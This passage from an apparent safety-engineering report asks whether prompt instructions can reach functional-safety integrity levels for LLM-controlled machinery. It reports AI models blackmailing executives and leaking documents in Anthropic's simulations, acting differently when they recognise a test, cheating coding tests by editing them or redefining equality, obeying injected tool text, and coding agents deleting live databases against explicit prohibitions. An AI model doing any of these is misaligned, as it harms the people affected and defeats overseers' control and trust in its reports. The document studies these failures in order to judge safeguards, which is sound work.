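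These figures come from one small model that gave one reply per command, and the researchers wrote the commands themselves. They only read the replies and did not execute any commands on a real or simulated machine, so a controller with its own range limits might have rejected some of the seven remaining actions. The instruction also made the input longer and changed its order, which could account for part of the effect.

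In another trial, models only had to answer "allow" or "deny", and the researchers added the machine's written rules to the input. The rules made Mistral 7B stricter. It denied 8 of the 35 out-of-range commands without them and 32 with them, so the number it failed to deny fell ninefold, from 27 to 3. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, became more permissive. Without the rules it denied everything, including all 49 harmless commands. With them it still denied all 35 out-of-range commands but only 18 of the harmless ones. On bypass requests, neither model's answers changed by more than chance could explain.

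### When the command alone cannot settle the answer

The command "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is safe when the machine's light curtain, a protective beam, is clear, and unsafe when something blocks the beam. Taukoor and colleagues call safety "text-identifiable" if every command has the same right answer in every state of the machine. With an interlock, a rule that blocks an action under certain conditions, safety isn't text-identifiable, and no procedure that reads only the command can be right in every case. Their proof is the one given for the tank. When two cases have identical inputs but opposite right answers, a model gets one of the two right on average.

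A safety instruction cannot solve this problem, because the instruction is also the same in both cases. Suppose the model allows the command with probability q, whatever the state of the light curtain. An instruction that lowers q from 0.5 to 0.05 makes both unsafe and legitimate starts ten times rarer. Someone who tested only the unsafe cases would report a risk reduction factor of 10, even though the model had only become more likely to refuse safe and unsafe commands alike.

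Even when the model knows the machine's state, a count of unsafe cases can mislead, because a model that denies almost every command will also do well on it. In the paired tests, the published scores imply that Mistral Small and Llama 3.1 8B, given both the rules and the state, each wrongly allowed 1 of 33 unsafe commands, which would be a factor of 33, well into SIL 1. Mistral Small also wrongly denied 1 of the 17 safe commands, while Llama denied 15. The paired scores reflect this difference, with 13 out of 15 for Mistral Small and 0 for Llama. Mistral Small was evidently using the state readings, since it correctly reversed both answers in 14 of the 15 pairs when the researchers swapped the readings within each pair. One failure in 33 is still weak evidence, because it is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 16 per cent.

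The researchers also tested two guard models, which are language models trained to flag harmful text before it reaches the main model. Both received only the commands. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands that depended on an interlock and missed 31 of the 35 out-of-range ones. Granite Guardian 3 missed only 2 of 87 bypass requests, which looks like a reduction by a factor of more than 40, but it also flagged 26 of the 49 harmless commands. It flagged 12 of the 28 interlock commands, but could not determine when those commands were safe without the machine's state.

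### Prohibitions on agents with a motive to disobey

A much stronger model did no better when its prompt also gave it a reason to break the rule. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a set of simulations called *Agentic Misalignment* in 2025. In one, Claude Opus 4 managed a fictional company's email with the stated goal of serving American interests. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with a system that had opposing goals. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs.

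The researchers then added three prohibitions to the system prompt, one of which forbade using personal affairs as leverage. The blackmail rate fell by a factor of 2.6, to 37 per cent. In a second scenario, the model could leak confidential blueprints to a rival firm. A prohibition on disclosing confidential information cut the leak rate by a factor of 1.3, from 96 to 75 per cent.

These rates come from scenarios that Anthropic had rewritten repeatedly to make harmful behaviour more likely, and in which it had closed off the harmless ways of reaching the goal, so they don't represent ordinary use. In control runs with no threat and no conflict of goals, Claude Opus 4 neither blackmailed anyone nor leaked anything. An instruction could not have lowered rates that were already zero, so the experiment would have given no factor for that setting.

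*From 8B to Frontier*, a later repeat on 22 models, included another scenario from Anthropic's study, in which the model could cancel an emergency call and leave the executive to die. The safety instruction told models not to jeopardise human safety, and each condition had 100 runs. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Harmful act | Without the instruction | With it | Risk reduction factor |
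|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Blackmail | 91% | 9% | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Blackmail | 95% | 10% | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cancelling the emergency call | 91% | 10–13% | 7–9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Leaking documents | 54% | 12% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Blackmail | 99% | 64% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Blackmail | 94% | 73% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Blackmail | 99% | 85% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | Blackmail | 72% | 74% | about 1 |

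Only GPT-4.1 reaches a factor of 10, and 9 failures in 100 runs are consistent with a true factor anywhere from about 6 to 22. Telling GPT-4.1 that a compliance team would review its actions, without forbidding anything, reduced the blackmail rate only to 71 per cent.

The newest models in the study, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, committed the harmful act in at most 1 per cent of runs under every condition, even when the prompt said that all strategies were acceptable, so the safety instruction does not explain their low rates. Anthropic attributes the improvement in its models to changes in training, and reports that training on a small set of chats in which the model advises people on ethical dilemmas brought the rate to zero.

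Recognising the test may also have helped some models reach a zero rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another of the models with a zero rate, identified the blackmail scenario as a test in its replies. In Anthropic's original experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that the situation was an evaluation. A follow-up from Anthropic describes other failures, including agents altering records and hiding a code change, so a model that scores zero in these three scenarios may still act against instructions in others.

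### Instructions against cheating

The largest reduction factor in these experiments comes from programming. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in coding exercises to contradict the written specification, so models could pass only by cheating. The loosest prompt told models to follow the specification, pass all the tests and leave the tests unmodified. The strictest told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to tailor the code to the tests.

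On short exercises, the strict wording cut the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 92 to 1 per cent, a factor of 92. It cut the rate of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, from over 85 to 33 per cent, a factor of roughly 2.6. On larger tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 66 per cent of cases with a looser prompt and 54 per cent with a strict one, a factor of only 1.2. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell from 55 to 50 per cent. The factor of 92 is also very sensitive to small changes in the lower rate, and would have been 46 if GPT-5 had cheated on 2 per cent of the short exercises instead of 1.

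All of these prompts prohibited changing the tests, so the experiment compares wordings and doesn't test what models do without an instruction. Many models, especially the Claude ones, changed the tests anyway. Others obeyed the rule literally but cheated in ways it didn't mention, for instance by redefining "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. On the larger tasks, letting models submit a request for human help and end the task worked better than strict wording alone. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero for all models but made their honest work somewhat worse.

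*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, found almost no benefit from instructions. The model o3 had to speed up a program that trains a language model, and it could get a top score by skipping the training. METR tried four additions to the prompt, with 20 runs each, and counted how often o3's first reply contained a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had a "nearly negligible effect", so the reduction factor was close to 1. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

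In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a small replication, o3 cheated in all ten runs of this task. It still cheated after the experimenter told it that it couldn't just copy the reference model, and after a complete rewrite of the instructions. When the experimenter added one sentence warning that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in only three of ten runs. The cheating returned when the task was rephrased as a casual request from a colleague, without the warning. The drop from ten runs to three suggests that the warning reduced cheating by a factor of 3.3, but ten runs are too few to distinguish a factor of 1.5 from one of 15.

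### Reminders and written rules for robots

Prompts do best in an experiment on keeping assistants to their assigned subject. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) gave models system prompts for narrow jobs, such as booking medical appointments, with explicit lists of what to refuse. They then asked questions outside those jobs, many disguised as legitimate requests. In one condition, they added a reminder after the user's message, telling the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. The baseline already included the full instructions, so the reduction factor measures only the effect of adding the reminder.

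| Model | Disguised requests answered, without reminder | With reminder | Risk reduction factor | Valid requests accepted, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 23.6% | 0.7% | 32 | 73%, 80% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 76.1% | 3.2% | 24 | 85%, 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 62.7% | 6.2% | 10 | 97%, 57% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 95.8% | 14.6% | 6.6 | 99.6%, 98% |
| Phi-4 15B | 72.3% | 20.0% | 3.6 | 95%, 84% |
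| Gemma-3 27B | 81.8% | 30.7% | 2.7 | 74%, 37% |
| GPT-5 | 36.7% | 26.6% | 1.4 | 99%, 98% |

With the reminder, Mistral and Qwen achieve a risk reduction factor well above 10 and accept slightly more valid requests than without it. Mistral's remaining failure rate of 0.7 per cent would fall in the SIL 2 band for rare demands. But the same reminder cut Mistral's acceptance of valid requests from 75 to 30 per cent in Chinese and from 67 to 19 per cent in Hindi. A different reminder, which asked models to reduce the user's question to its simplest form before answering, made Gemma answer 36 per cent of undisguised off-topic questions instead of 6 per cent, a risk reduction factor of about 0.16. The questions were harmless, such as school arithmetic, so a failure is a breach of scope and not a hazard.

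The evidence for vehicles is poor. Dewangan and Msahli (2026), in *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, sent simulated malicious messages to models that process traffic and roadside information. A safety prompt reduced the attack success rate from 100 to about 96 per cent, a factor of 1.04. However, eight models scored within about one percentage point of each other, including GPT-2, which predates the training that makes models follow instructions. In a later stage of the study, the unguarded models produced unsafe output in only 0.6 per cent of attacks. The low factor agrees with the pessimistic results elsewhere, but relying on it would be unwise.

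In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) put written rules for robots in a model's prompt and asked it to judge proposed actions, some of which came from hospital injury reports. On the injury cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro misjudged 10.3 per cent without rules and 5.3 per cent with the best rule set, a reduction by a factor of 1.9. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics raised its error rate to 12.4 per cent, although they slightly helped GPT-4 Turbo. These error rates combine missed dangers with false alarms. The question also differed between conditions, because the model was asked whether an action was undesirable when it had no rules, and whether the action broke the rules when it had them. A model that correctly judges a described action to be unsafe may also still carry it out when it controls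 a robot.

DeepMind's follow-up, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), includes a test of whether models keep to written limits for a particular robot, such as how much force it may use. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in service, every major model in that test, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the limits at least 30 per cent of the time. Even if a robot would break its limits every time without the instruction, the instruction would reduce violations by a factor of 3.3 at most.

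### Why the factors vary so much

Some of the variation follows from how an instruction works. In the simplified account of the tank, the sentence about the inlet valve shifts the difference between the model's scores for opening and refusing. A fixed shift divides the odds of the forbidden act by a fixed number, k. If the model would commit the act with probability p without the instruction, a little algebra gives

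risk reduction factor = p + k × (1 − p)

An instruction that always divides the odds by 100 would therefore produce these results:

| Chance of the act without the instruction | Chance with it | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 99 |
| 50% | 1% | 50 |
| 90% | 8% | 11 |
| 99% | 50% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 91% | 1.1 |

The instruction is equally strong in every row, but it protects least where the model is most likely to act unsafely without it. This may partly explain why scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour tend to yield low factors.

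It can't be the whole reason, because the strength of the effect varies too. Claude Opus 4 started at 96 per cent in both of Anthropic's scenarios, but the prohibitions divided the odds of blackmail by about 41 and the odds of a leak by only 8. A rule can be easier to apply in one situation than in another, or the conflicting goal can be stronger. Training matters as well, since the same reminder helped Qwen-3 far more than GPT-5.

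### Why a factor does not carry over to another use

A plant's overall reduction factor depends on its mix of hazardous requests. Across all 132 hazardous commands in the Singapore trial, the instruction cut proposed actions from 123 to 83, a factor of 1.5. With the same model and instruction, the factor would be 4.3 if a plant received only out-of-range requests, and there would be no reduction if it received only false claims of approval.

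Requests on which an instruction has no effect also limit the overall factor. If they account for a share s of the unsafe actions that would happen without the instruction, the factor can't exceed 1/s, however well the instruction works on other requests. The false claims of approval accounted for 10 of the 123 unsafe proposals, so even if the instruction had prevented all the others, the factor would have been only about 12. To reach the factor of 1,000 that the tank needs, such requests could account for no more than one in 1,000 of the unsafe actions that would happen without the instruction.

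The rest of the input also affects how often a model behaves unsafely. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, without the prohibitions, and its rate of leaking documents ranged from 2 to 84 per cent. In *From 8B to Frontier*, a prompt that permitted all strategies raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's leak rate from 54 to 100 per cent. Editing a sentence about the assistant's purpose may therefore change how often it breaks a safety rule elsewhere in the prompt.

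Earlier messages can have a similar effect. Lei and colleagues tested an assistant for personnel questions, running on Llama-3.3 70B. It refused 69 per cent of disguised off-topic requests at the start of a conversation, but only 3 per cent of the next ones after it had answered one such request. Operators at a plant might keep one conversation open for a whole shift, so a test that starts a new conversation for each request would miss this effect. The plant would have to measure the factor on its own requests, with the model, system prompt and conversation length it uses, and measure it again whenever one of these changed.

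## How often do models break instructions in benchmarks and in use?

To calculate a PFD, an engineer needs to know how often a model violates an instruction, as well as how much the instruction helps. Several groups have measured the violation rate in tests where part of the model's input contradicts a higher-priority instruction.

### Results from IH-Benchmark

In *IH-BENCHMARK* (2026), McCauley, Kan and Martin, all of the AI security company HiddenLayer, ran 32 model configurations through 2,688 scenarios, five times each. Of these scenarios, 2,323 contain a conflict and the other 365 are controls without one.

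In 499 of the conflicts, the user asks for something the system prompt forbids. In the other 1,824, the user makes an ordinary request, such as a summary of recent emails, but the text the tool returns contains an unauthorised instruction. This is prompt injection, text in the model's input that gets the model to act on instructions from someone with no authority to give them. Some of these scenarios run in simulators of a coding agent, a shop assistant and a health support desk, where the model chooses its own tool calls.

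Overall compliance ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 per cent. The models complied in 84.6 per cent of cases on average when users contradicted the system prompt, and in 69.6 per cent when tool text contradicted the user. The table gives some of these results as failure rates, which are easier to compare with a PFD.

| Model | Overall failure rate | User contradicts system prompt | Tool text contradicts user |
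|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 2.2% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.8% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.5% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B (reasoning) | 5.7% | 4.4% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 23.1% | 7.3% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.6% | 28.9% | 66.3% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 67.1% | 39.6% | 94.6% |
| Mean of all 32 | 22.9% | 15.4% | 30.4% |

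A good score on one kind of conflict doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. Grok 4.20 resisted users about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it obeyed injected instructions in more than a third of cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

A model could pass many of these tests by refusing to do anything. To check for this, McCauley and colleagues examined 10,000 passes from the tool scenarios and found that the model had fully or substantially completed the user's task in 96 per cent of them. The models failed 3.4 per cent of the system-prompt controls and 1.7 per cent of the tool controls, so a small part of the failure rate probably comes from ordinary mistakes.

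### Which instructions models break

The next table gives failure rates by the kind of instruction at stake, for all 32 configurations and for GPT-5.4, the best of them.

| What the instruction governs | User contradicts system prompt: mean | GPT-5.4 | Tool text contradicts user: mean | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and wording | 15.5% | 2.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| Accurate, complete reporting | 15.5% | 1.2% | 33.3% | 2.0% |
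| Disclosure of information | 18.0% | 4.5% | 19.7% | 0% |
| Which tools the model may use | 29.0% | 0% | 22.3% | 0.4% |
| Settings and targets of a tool call | 8.5% | 0% | 23.3% | 0.7% |
| Topics and opinions | 6.2% | 2.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Keeping to the user's task | not tested | not tested | 33.4% | 1.2% |

The mixing tank's instruction restricts the use of a tool, and users got models to break this kind of rule more often than any other. Models broke a ban on all tools in 46.8 per cent of cases, a ban on all tools but one in 29.6 per cent, and a ban on a single named tool in 10.5 per cent. The tank's rule names a single action, which should help. But it applies only when the tank is more than 90 per cent full, whereas the benchmark's bans on named tools don't depend on the state of a machine. Taukoor and colleagues found that small models often failed on rules that do depend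 on it.

Models followed injected instructions to misreport what a tool had returned in 54.6 per cent of cases, and to skip a tool call that the user's task required in 36.1 per cent. If such instructions turned up in a plant's maintenance log, a model could report a false tank level or skip a level check. Models took plainly unauthorised actions, such as closing other people's support tickets, in only 6 per cent of cases.

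### Stronger wording and indirect requests

McCauley and colleagues compared three versions of the same rule on 99 conflicts between user and system prompt. Models broke the plainly stated rule in 21.7 per cent of cases. Adding instructions to ignore attempts to override the rule cut the rate by a factor of about 3, to 6.8 per cent.

The strictest version also prescribed the exact wording of the refusal, and the failure rate rose to 15 per cent. DeepSeek V3.1's rate rose from 11.4 to 58.9 per cent. A model that kept the original rule but refused in its own words also failed, so the higher rates don't necessarily mean that models broke that rule more often.

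With injected instructions, the average failure rate was 36.6 per cent when the system prompt gave no warning about tool text, 30.7 per cent with a brief warning and 23.8 per cent with a detailed one. The benefit varied widely between models. Without a warning, Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had almost the same failure rate, 69.0 and 68.4 per cent. The detailed warning cut Grok's rate to 11.1 per cent but Nova's only to 64.8 per cent.

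Five configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no failures on the 99 conflicts once the rule included the clauses against overriding it. In those conflicts, the user openly asked for the forbidden thing. When the user instead made an ordinary-looking request that required it, GPT-5.4 failed in 1.9 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.4 per cent, although the rule was worded just as strongly. An operator is more likely to say "the batch is short, top up the tank" than "ignore the level limit and open the valve", so the results for indirect requests are probably the better guide to how models would behave in a plant.

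### Does a failure rate of 2.2 per cent reach SIL 1?

GPT-5.4's overall failure rate of 0.022 is within the PFD band for SIL 1 (0.01 to 0.1). Seven other configurations are also within the band, and a ninth is on its edge. None has a rate below 0.01, where SIL 2 begins. Calling any of these models a SIL 1 safeguard would still be wrong.

The 2.2 per cent figure gives equal weight to each kind of instruction in IH-Benchmark, however often it would matter in use, so it isn't the probability of failure for any real set of demands. McCauley and colleagues note that the benchmark's categories don't represent how frequent or severe incidents are in deployment. GPT-5.4's measured failure rate would be zero at a site where every demand was a user asking for a forbidden tool, but 12.4 per cent, which is outside SIL 1, if every demand was tool text with an instruction to change the format of an answer.

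Most of the forbidden acts are also harmless, such as using a certain word. The researchers chose them so that a model's reluctance to do harm wouldn't affect the results. A model might follow an instruction about operating a valve more reliably than one about using a word. If so, the benchmark overstates the danger, but only tests with valves could confirm that.

The result most relevant to the tank is that GPT-5.4 broke no tool restrictions set in the system prompt across 180 scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of a plant's hazardous requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent. SIL 1 allows at most 0.9 per cent at ten hazardous requests a year.

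The larger set of 1,824 tool scenarios comes from only 76 underlying cases, so it provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. Each case appears in 24 variants, which combine three levels of warning, two phrasings of the user's request and four ways of presenting the injected instruction.

The scoring also adds some uncertainty. A language model helps to grade 1,103 of the scenarios. It agreed with human graders on all 300 responses in a check, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of around 1 per cent. Such an error rate would be tolerable for ranking models, but it is about half the failure rate that the benchmark reports for GPT-5.4.

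The hourly limits also apply to the tank because it has ten demands a year. At that rate, a failure probability of 0.022 gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, two and a half times the SIL 1 limit. The benchmark also covers only the model and its input, not the level transmitter or the valve.

### Agents doing ordinary work

Rabanser and colleagues measured how reliably agents behave when nobody is attacking them. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. For the airline tasks, a language model checked the full record of each run for violations of four rules against unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who tried to get round the airline's policy.

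The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. Each model had only 130 runs on these tasks, so one violation is 0.8 per cent of its runs, close to the highest failure probability that SIL 1 allows for the tank.

The study's measure of consistency shows whether a model gets the same result each time it repeats a task. If p is the share of runs in which the model succeeds, its consistency on that task is

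(2p − 1)²

and the model's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task on which the model always succeeds scores 1, one success in four out of five runs scores 0.36, and three out of five scores 0.04. Always failing also scores 1, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. A low score does mean that a single successful test says little about the next attempt.

All 15 models had modest scores, and the newest were not reliably better. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers turned off random sampling wherever the model allowed it, but results can vary even then because tiny rounding differences depend on how busy the server is. A plant that uses a hosted model therefore can't assume the same input will always produce the same output.

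The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. That may be harmless when looking up a fact, but an operator filling a tank has to close the drain before opening the inlet. Some models' success rates also changed noticeably when the researchers reworded a task without changing its meaning.

Rabanser and colleagues left rule violations out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent.

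### Where the failure happens

In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) of NVIDIA studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer. To follow the instruction hierarchy, a model has to find the relevant instructions in its input, decide which one prevails, and answer accordingly. The researchers used the written working to identify the step at which each failure occurred.

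One study tested how Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handle conflicts between a system instruction and a later user request. It placed zero, four or eight harmless, unrelated exchanges between the instruction and the request. At each length, each model faced 541 conflicts about the form of its answer and 1,860 about safety, such as attempts to extract a protected access code.

Failures generally became more common as the conversation grew longer. When the instructions conflicted over form, Qwen at first identified both but followed the wrong one. In longer conversations, it increasingly missed the system instruction. Gemma shifted in the same direction, though it failed less often. In the safety conflicts, most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures came at the last step, when its reasoning reached the right decision but its answer contradicted it. In one safety example, a user asked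 a model for its system instructions as pseudocode. The model's reasoning included the rule that a secret code must not appear in the answer, but the model wrote out the instructions with the code included.

In a separate test, the system prompt told Gemma to answer only in English, and the user later asked for an answer in French. Gemma followed the system prompt in 61.7 per cent of cases after one inserted exchange and in none after eight. Yet it was almost always right when the researchers asked it directly whether the instructions conflicted, even in the long conversations. So the model could still find the system instruction and recognise the conflict, but didn't do so reliably while answering the user.

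Reading a model's written reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for checking its commands. A model at the tank could write "the level is 95 per cent, so the valve must stay closed" and then command the valve to open. Kariyappa and Suh also caution that the written reasoning may not always show how the model reached its answer, and they used another language model to sort the failures into types.

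### Developers' own figures

Training can lower failure rates. OpenAI's *Instruction hierarchy challenge* reports results for GPT-5 Mini before and after extra training on conflicts between instructions. On Tensor Trust, a set of attacks devised by players of an online game, the failure rate fell from 14 to 6 per cent when users attacked a system instruction, and from 24 to 9 per cent when they attacked a developer's instruction. On hand-written tests from the RealGuardrails collection, it fell from 18 to 11 per cent. These gains are useful, but the remaining rates are well above the tank's limit of 0.1 per cent.

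OpenAI's later models appear to do much better on at least one test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

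A failure rate of zero in one test doesn't show how a model will behave in other situations, and its weight as evidence depends on the number of trials. Such a result could mean that newer models will soon make the older failure rates irrelevant, but it isn't enough to show this. OpenAI says in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should take account of the remaining failures, limits in its monitoring, and evidence that the model can recognise evaluations.

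### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the project was under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to live systems, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

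In functional safety terms, the demand came when the agent was about to run a command that would change the live database, which by its own account was after some queries came back empty. The instruction to wait for approval then failed. Nothing outside the model stopped the command either, so whatever form the freeze took, it evidently didn't block the agent's access to the database. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but a model can generate a plausible explanation without access to the real cause.

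A similar failure hit PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in late April 2026. The coding agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026). During a routine job in a test environment, the agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. The volume held the company's live database and its backups.

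Here the demand arose when the agent chose deletion to get around the credential problem, and again the instruction failed. Three other barriers could have stopped the accident or limited the damage, but TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains why none did. The agent's access tokens had broad permissions that let it reach live systems from the test environment. Railway's interface accepted the deletion without asking for confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the live data, so a single command destroyed both, which makes this a common cause failure.

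OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups* reports that the story ended well thanks to Railway's help. Even if Railway recovered everything, PocketOS couldn't have counted on this as a safeguard, because the recovery came after the accident and depended on another company.

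PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) makes a similar point about a database incident in which one failure could affect both live and recovery data. The possible damage depends on what an agent is able to do, and a warning in the prompt does not change that. An access token that worked only in the test environment would have protected the live database however the model interpreted its instructions.

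Claude Opus 4.6 is also the model that never followed an injected instruction in IH-Benchmark. The two results are consistent because the benchmark measures whether a model follows forbidden requests from a user or in a piece of text. At PocketOS, the agent chose to make the deletion without being asked, while trying to complete a legitimate task, so even a perfect score on the benchmark would have been little reassurance. OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their permitted target comes closer to measuring this kind of failure.

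### What incident reports cannot show

These incidents show that a model can break a clear prohibition in real use, with serious results. They can't show how often this happens, because that requires a count of demands as well as failures, and incident reports contain only some of the failures. If agents like the one at PocketOS had faced 50 similar situations where they might delete something, one deletion would suggest a PFD of 2 per cent, compared with 0.001 per cent if they had faced 100,000.

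Nobody publishes the number of times an agent could have deleted a database and didn't. Those occasions are as hard to count as the times a model might have opened the tank's valve on its own initiative. Many failures also go unreported, because a company may prefer to keep quiet, a permission check may block the command before anyone notices, or the damage may be too minor for news coverage, such as a deleted test file.

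Heavy use can produce regular incidents even when each demand is very likely to end safely. Suppose that developers give coding agents a million tasks a day, that one task in 1,000 creates a situation in which deletion looks like a solution, and that the agents break their instructions in one of every 10,000 such situations. They would wrongly delete something every ten days on average, even though a PFD of 0.0001 is ten times better than the tank requires. A yearly rise in reports could therefore mean that agents have become less reliable or that more people use them.

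## Can testing show that a prompt is reliable enough?

Engineers at the hypothetical plant could connect the model to a simulated mixing tank, send it thousands of hazardous requests and count how often the valve opens. They want to show that it opens on at most one request in 1,000. The best possible result is no failures, and a short calculation gives the number of failure-free tests they would need.

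### The zero-failure rule

If the model fails on each request with probability p, and the tests are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want n to be so large that a model with a failure probability of p or worse would rarely get through. If "rarely" means at most 5 per cent of the time, then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p.

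| Claimed failure probability | Tests with no failure, 95% confidence | Tests with no failure, 99% confidence | Tests with one failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |

Showing that a prompt meets the tank's target of 0.001 therefore requires 2,995 hazardous test requests without a failure. Showing that it reaches SIL 1 requires 341, because SIL 1 allows a failure probability of 0.9 per cent at ten requests a year.

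A confidence of 95 per cent means that software worse than the target has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It doesn't mean that the prompt has a 95 per cent chance of meeting its target. Anyone who tests enough poor prompts will eventually see one pass by luck. If 20 prompts each fail on exactly one request in 1,000, and each gets its own 2,995 tests, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one prompt passes all its tests.

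The rule would also often reject models that are better than the target. A model that fails on one request in 2,000 has half the target failure rate, but it would pass all 2,995 tests without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. A model with a tenth of the target failure rate would pass 74 per cent of the time.

If one test fails, the requirement rises from 2,995 tests to 4,742, but this option exists only if the engineers decided beforehand to allow one failure. If they reword the prompt to fix the failure, they have to start counting again from zero, because the earlier passes were for a different prompt. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes a similar point about repairs to ordinary software. A bad repair can reduce reliability by any amount, so the only way to become confident in a repair seems to be to run the software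 for a long time without seeing a failure.

### Annex D and the limits of testing

IEC 61508 includes the same arithmetic in Annex D of its seventh part. BSI's *BS IEC 61508-7* (2000), the British edition, lists the annex as "informative", so it is guidance, not a requirement. The annex covers existing software with a record of use. For a function that works continuously, the calculation counts hours of operation instead of tests. A company would need 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, without a failure to claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, the limit for SIL 1.

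Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, find the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. They have heard from assessors that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their logs and claim a SIL. This generally doesn't work, because the logs don't meet the conditions for the calculation. The software has to begin each demand from a known state, its failure probability has to stay constant, the record has to include every failure, and future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past ones.

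"Exactly" here means identical, not similar. A rare combination of inputs can switch some software into a maintenance mode in which the safety function doesn't work. If the supplier's logs don't contain that combination but a new plant occasionally produces it, the software will fail there, even though every other input matches the logs. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program didn't depend on satellite positioning signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

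The annex particularly recommends its approach for operating systems. In the mailing-list post *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Ladkin (2015) takes this as a clear sign that the annex needs revising, since an operating system probably never receives the same sequence of inputs twice between start-up and shutdown. According to *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, the standard's average PFD mainly describes how much of the time hardware is unable to act, given its test intervals and repair times. Tests of a prompt instead estimate the chance of failure on each demand.

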